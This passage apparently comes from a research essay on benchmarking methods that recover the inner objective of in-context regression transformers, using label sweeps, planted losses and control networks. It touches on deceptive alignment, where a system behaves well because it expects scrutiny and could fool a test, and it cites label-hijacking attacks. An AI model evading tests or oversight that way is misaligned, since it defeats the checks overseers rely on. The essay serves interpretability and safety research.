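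Sensitivities, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query, are more informative because in a linear network they give the entire regression vector. Their cosine similarity ignores length, so a network whose predictions were all half the correct size would still score 1. Von Oswald and colleagues also measured distances, which would reveal this error. In a nonlinear network, a derivative describes the prediction only near the query where it is taken.

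A match in the weights rules out every hypothesis that makes different predictions on any input, but it cannot distinguish between different descriptions of the same computation. For example, *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) describes the forward pass of an attention layer as one gradient step on a free energy, a function of the token's own vector. This description applies to the same kind of layer but contains no regression weight. Comparing weights can also lead us to reject a correct hypothesis, as may have happened when averaging failed for the five-layer networks.

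A probe can decode a quantity that the network doesn't use. If a probe decodes $X^\top y$, the network could be running any of the regression algorithms described so far, or taking a step on the dot-product objective.

Interventions, in which researchers change an activation and watch the effect, show that a network uses a quantity, but they have to target the right place. In the two-example problem, the first layer of a least-squares network changes the labels to 1.5 and 3, and the second layer adds 0.375 to the weight. If we overwrite these labels with the original 2 and 4, the second layer adds 0.5, as the least-squares hypothesis predicts. But the second layer of a dot-product network would respond to the new labels in the same way. The two networks differ in what the first layer writes into the context, so intervening only on the second layer's input can't distinguish them.

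### Varying one label

A simple recovery test changes one label and watches the prediction. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published experiment. Suppose that a network takes one step from zero on an unknown loss, and that the context is again $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$. If we put the query at 1, the prediction equals the weight. We then change the second label and leave everything else as it was. With a step of 0.1, four possible networks would predict:

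| Second label | Squared error | Mean absolute error | Huber loss, threshold 5 | Squared error, normalized gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| −4 | −0.3 | −0.05 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Raising the label from 4 to 8 raises the squared-error network's prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. The absolute-error network's prediction stays at 0.15 because the gradient of the absolute error depends only on the sign of each error. We don't need a hypothesis about the exact loss to run this test, and we could trace the derivative of an unfamiliar loss point by point by sweeping the label over many values. The sweep has to be wide because the Huber loss looks exactly like squared error below a label of 5.

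The last column shows one way a recovery method can fail. Normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so with a single weight every step has the same size. The network therefore responds to the label much as the absolute-error network does, even though it descends the squared error. With several weights, the direction of the step would still change with the label and reveal more about the objective.

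A straight-line response is also ambiguous, because it shows only that the prediction is a sum of the labels, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the inputs. This is true of one gradient step, ten steps, exact least squares, ridge regression with any penalty, and the dot-product objective. It is also true of a softmax average that merely retrieves labels from similar examples. To rule out retrieval, we could raise the label of an example whose input points away from the query. This can lower the prediction in regression, but it always raises an average with positive weights.

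Networks that memorize a list of tasks could also produce misleading test results, for a different reason. With the earlier list of weights, 2 and −1, a noise variance of 0.25 and a single example with input 1, the estimate jumps from −0.92 to 1.92 as the example's label rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Raising the label further to 2 adds only another 0.08. The network scores its candidates by squared error, and the response flattens because the list of candidates is short, but the flattening looks like the effect of a loss that limits the influence of outliers.

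The hijacking attacks of Anwar and colleagues are the closest published work to this test. Label attacks on GPT-2-style networks usually had to alter several labels, whereas altering one is enough when predictions are linear in the labels. This suggests that these networks respond less than proportionally to extreme labels, although a search of only 100 steps may not have reached extreme enough labels. Longer contexts made the networks more resistant to a fixed number of altered examples, but not to a fixed proportion. Any method that averages over the context should behave this way, so the result doesn't help identify the loss.

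### A graded test set

A good test set would start with layers whose code contains the loss. Researchers could build otherwise identical layers with squared error, Huber loss, a fourth-power error and the dot-product objective, and test whether a method can tell them apart. With these layers, a mistake would clearly come from the method, provided the prompts make the losses differ.

The next test is to recover a ridge penalty, which is a number. For the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, penalties of 0, 1 and 10 give weights of 2, 1.67 and 0.67. If the context repeats the two pairs a hundred times, the weights are 2, 1.996 and 1.96, so a method has to use short contexts or report that it can't determine the penalty. Scoring would also have to accept equivalent descriptions. Hill and colleagues mention that training a linear model on inputs with added Gaussian noise can amount to ridge regression.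 For noise of variance $s^2$ and $N$ examples, the equivalent penalty is $Ns^2$, so a fixed penalty and a fixed noise variance match at only one context length.

Networks that learned their procedure would be harder test items. Researchers could train them to reproduce the output of a chosen solver, as Hagiwara did with exact least squares. This fixes the behaviour but not the mechanism, so they would have to confirm the objective from the weights before adding a network to the set. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) suggests a candidate with a different loss and a less obvious step rule. The next-state predictors are also in this harder group. Each objective should appear in networks from several training recipes and random seeds, given how much the recipe matters for language models.

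The set also needs controls. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a trained network may have no inner objective, since its algorithm may not be an optimizer. Suitable controls are networks with random weights, networks that average labels by similarity, and next-state predictors whose training sequences all followed the same rule, so that they could store it. A method should find no inner objective in any of these. On a network that computes the least-squares solution in closed form, the method should get two separate scores, one for identifying the function the network minimizes and one for detecting that the network doesn't search.

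*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) is a precedent for this format. In its benchmark, AI agents explain 84 small transformers from InterpBench, and the variety of tasks makes it harder for an agent to rely on circuits it remembers from the literature. That danger is especially serious here, because an agent that has read the 2022 paper could answer "gradient descent on squared error" without examining the network, and it would often be right. To detect this, a test needs networks with planted losses that nobody would guess.

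One way to score a verbal answer is to have someone rebuild the network from it. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) did this with 200-word descriptions and compared the results with control networks rebuilt without a description. On algorithmic tasks, the networks built from descriptions were fully accurate and had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for the controls. On language tasks, their predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with those of the originals. The controls reached 0.51, so the 0.74 alone would overstate how much the descriptions helped. For recovered objectives, the fair control is a network built by someone who knows only that the original does regression, and the comparison should use prompts on which the planted losses lead to different predictions.

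### How far the analogy goes

Regression transformers are poor stand-ins for the misaligned optimizer that worries safety researchers, because their objective is to fit a few numbers in a prompt and doesn't involve anything outside it.

These networks' inner objective also serves the base objective, because minimizing squared error on the context is a good way to predict the query's label, which is what training rewards. The false pairs are a useful exception, but they arise from a mismatch between prompts and training data. The kind of system people fear would pursue its own goal even if it understood what its designers wanted.

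A gradient step also involves no search, since it doesn't compare alternatives, let alone sequences of actions with consequences several moves later. The maze-solving transformers would be a better test in this respect, and so would the hand-built networks of Bai and colleagues, which score several ridge penalties on held-out examples and favour the best.

*High level interpretability* gives deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well because it expects scrutiny, as a reason not to rely on behaviour alone. This concern doesn't apply to a regression network, which has no representation of an overseer, so its predictions on unusual prompts are reliable evidence about its algorithm. The label-variation test depends on this, because a system that recognized the test could respond as if it were minimizing a different loss.

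*Sparse Transformer* (2026) addresses a different weakness of toy models, which is that they don't process natural language. It provides 35 models trained on ordinary text, whose neurons serve as known units for testing interpretability methods. These models have known features but still lack a known objective.

### Whether failure here predicts failure elsewhere

The usual reply is that if a method can't find a squared-error objective in a network with a few thousand weights, where the objective isn't concealed, it is unlikely to find a concealed goal in a model with a trillion weights. This follows only if the larger model presents every difficulty that the small network does, and whether it does depends on the method.

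A method that claims to recover objectives from the weights or activations of any neural network should be able to distinguish squared error from Huber loss on prompts where they differ, and it should not find objectives in random networks. If it fails either test, there is little reason to trust it on a large language model, which would present the same ambiguities between losses, step rules and coordinates, and has more parameters.

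Other methods need something the regression network lacks. Several of the auditing teams' techniques require a model that can produce text, and probing for targets requires a list of possible targets, such as cheese or a red gem. *High level interpretability* expects objectives to become more explicit, and easier to detect, in systems that search in complex environments. If that is right, a detector built for explicit goals could miss the squared error implicit in an attention layer and still work on a capable planner. Such a detector should still be tested, but on maze solvers, and its supporters should be able to say beforehand which small networks it ought to handle.

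No method can extract a unique loss from the one-layer network, so a method that doesn't pick one should get full marks. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a method could pass every regression item by assuming that the objective is a sum of errors over example pairs. That assumption would be useless for a model whose goal has no such form.
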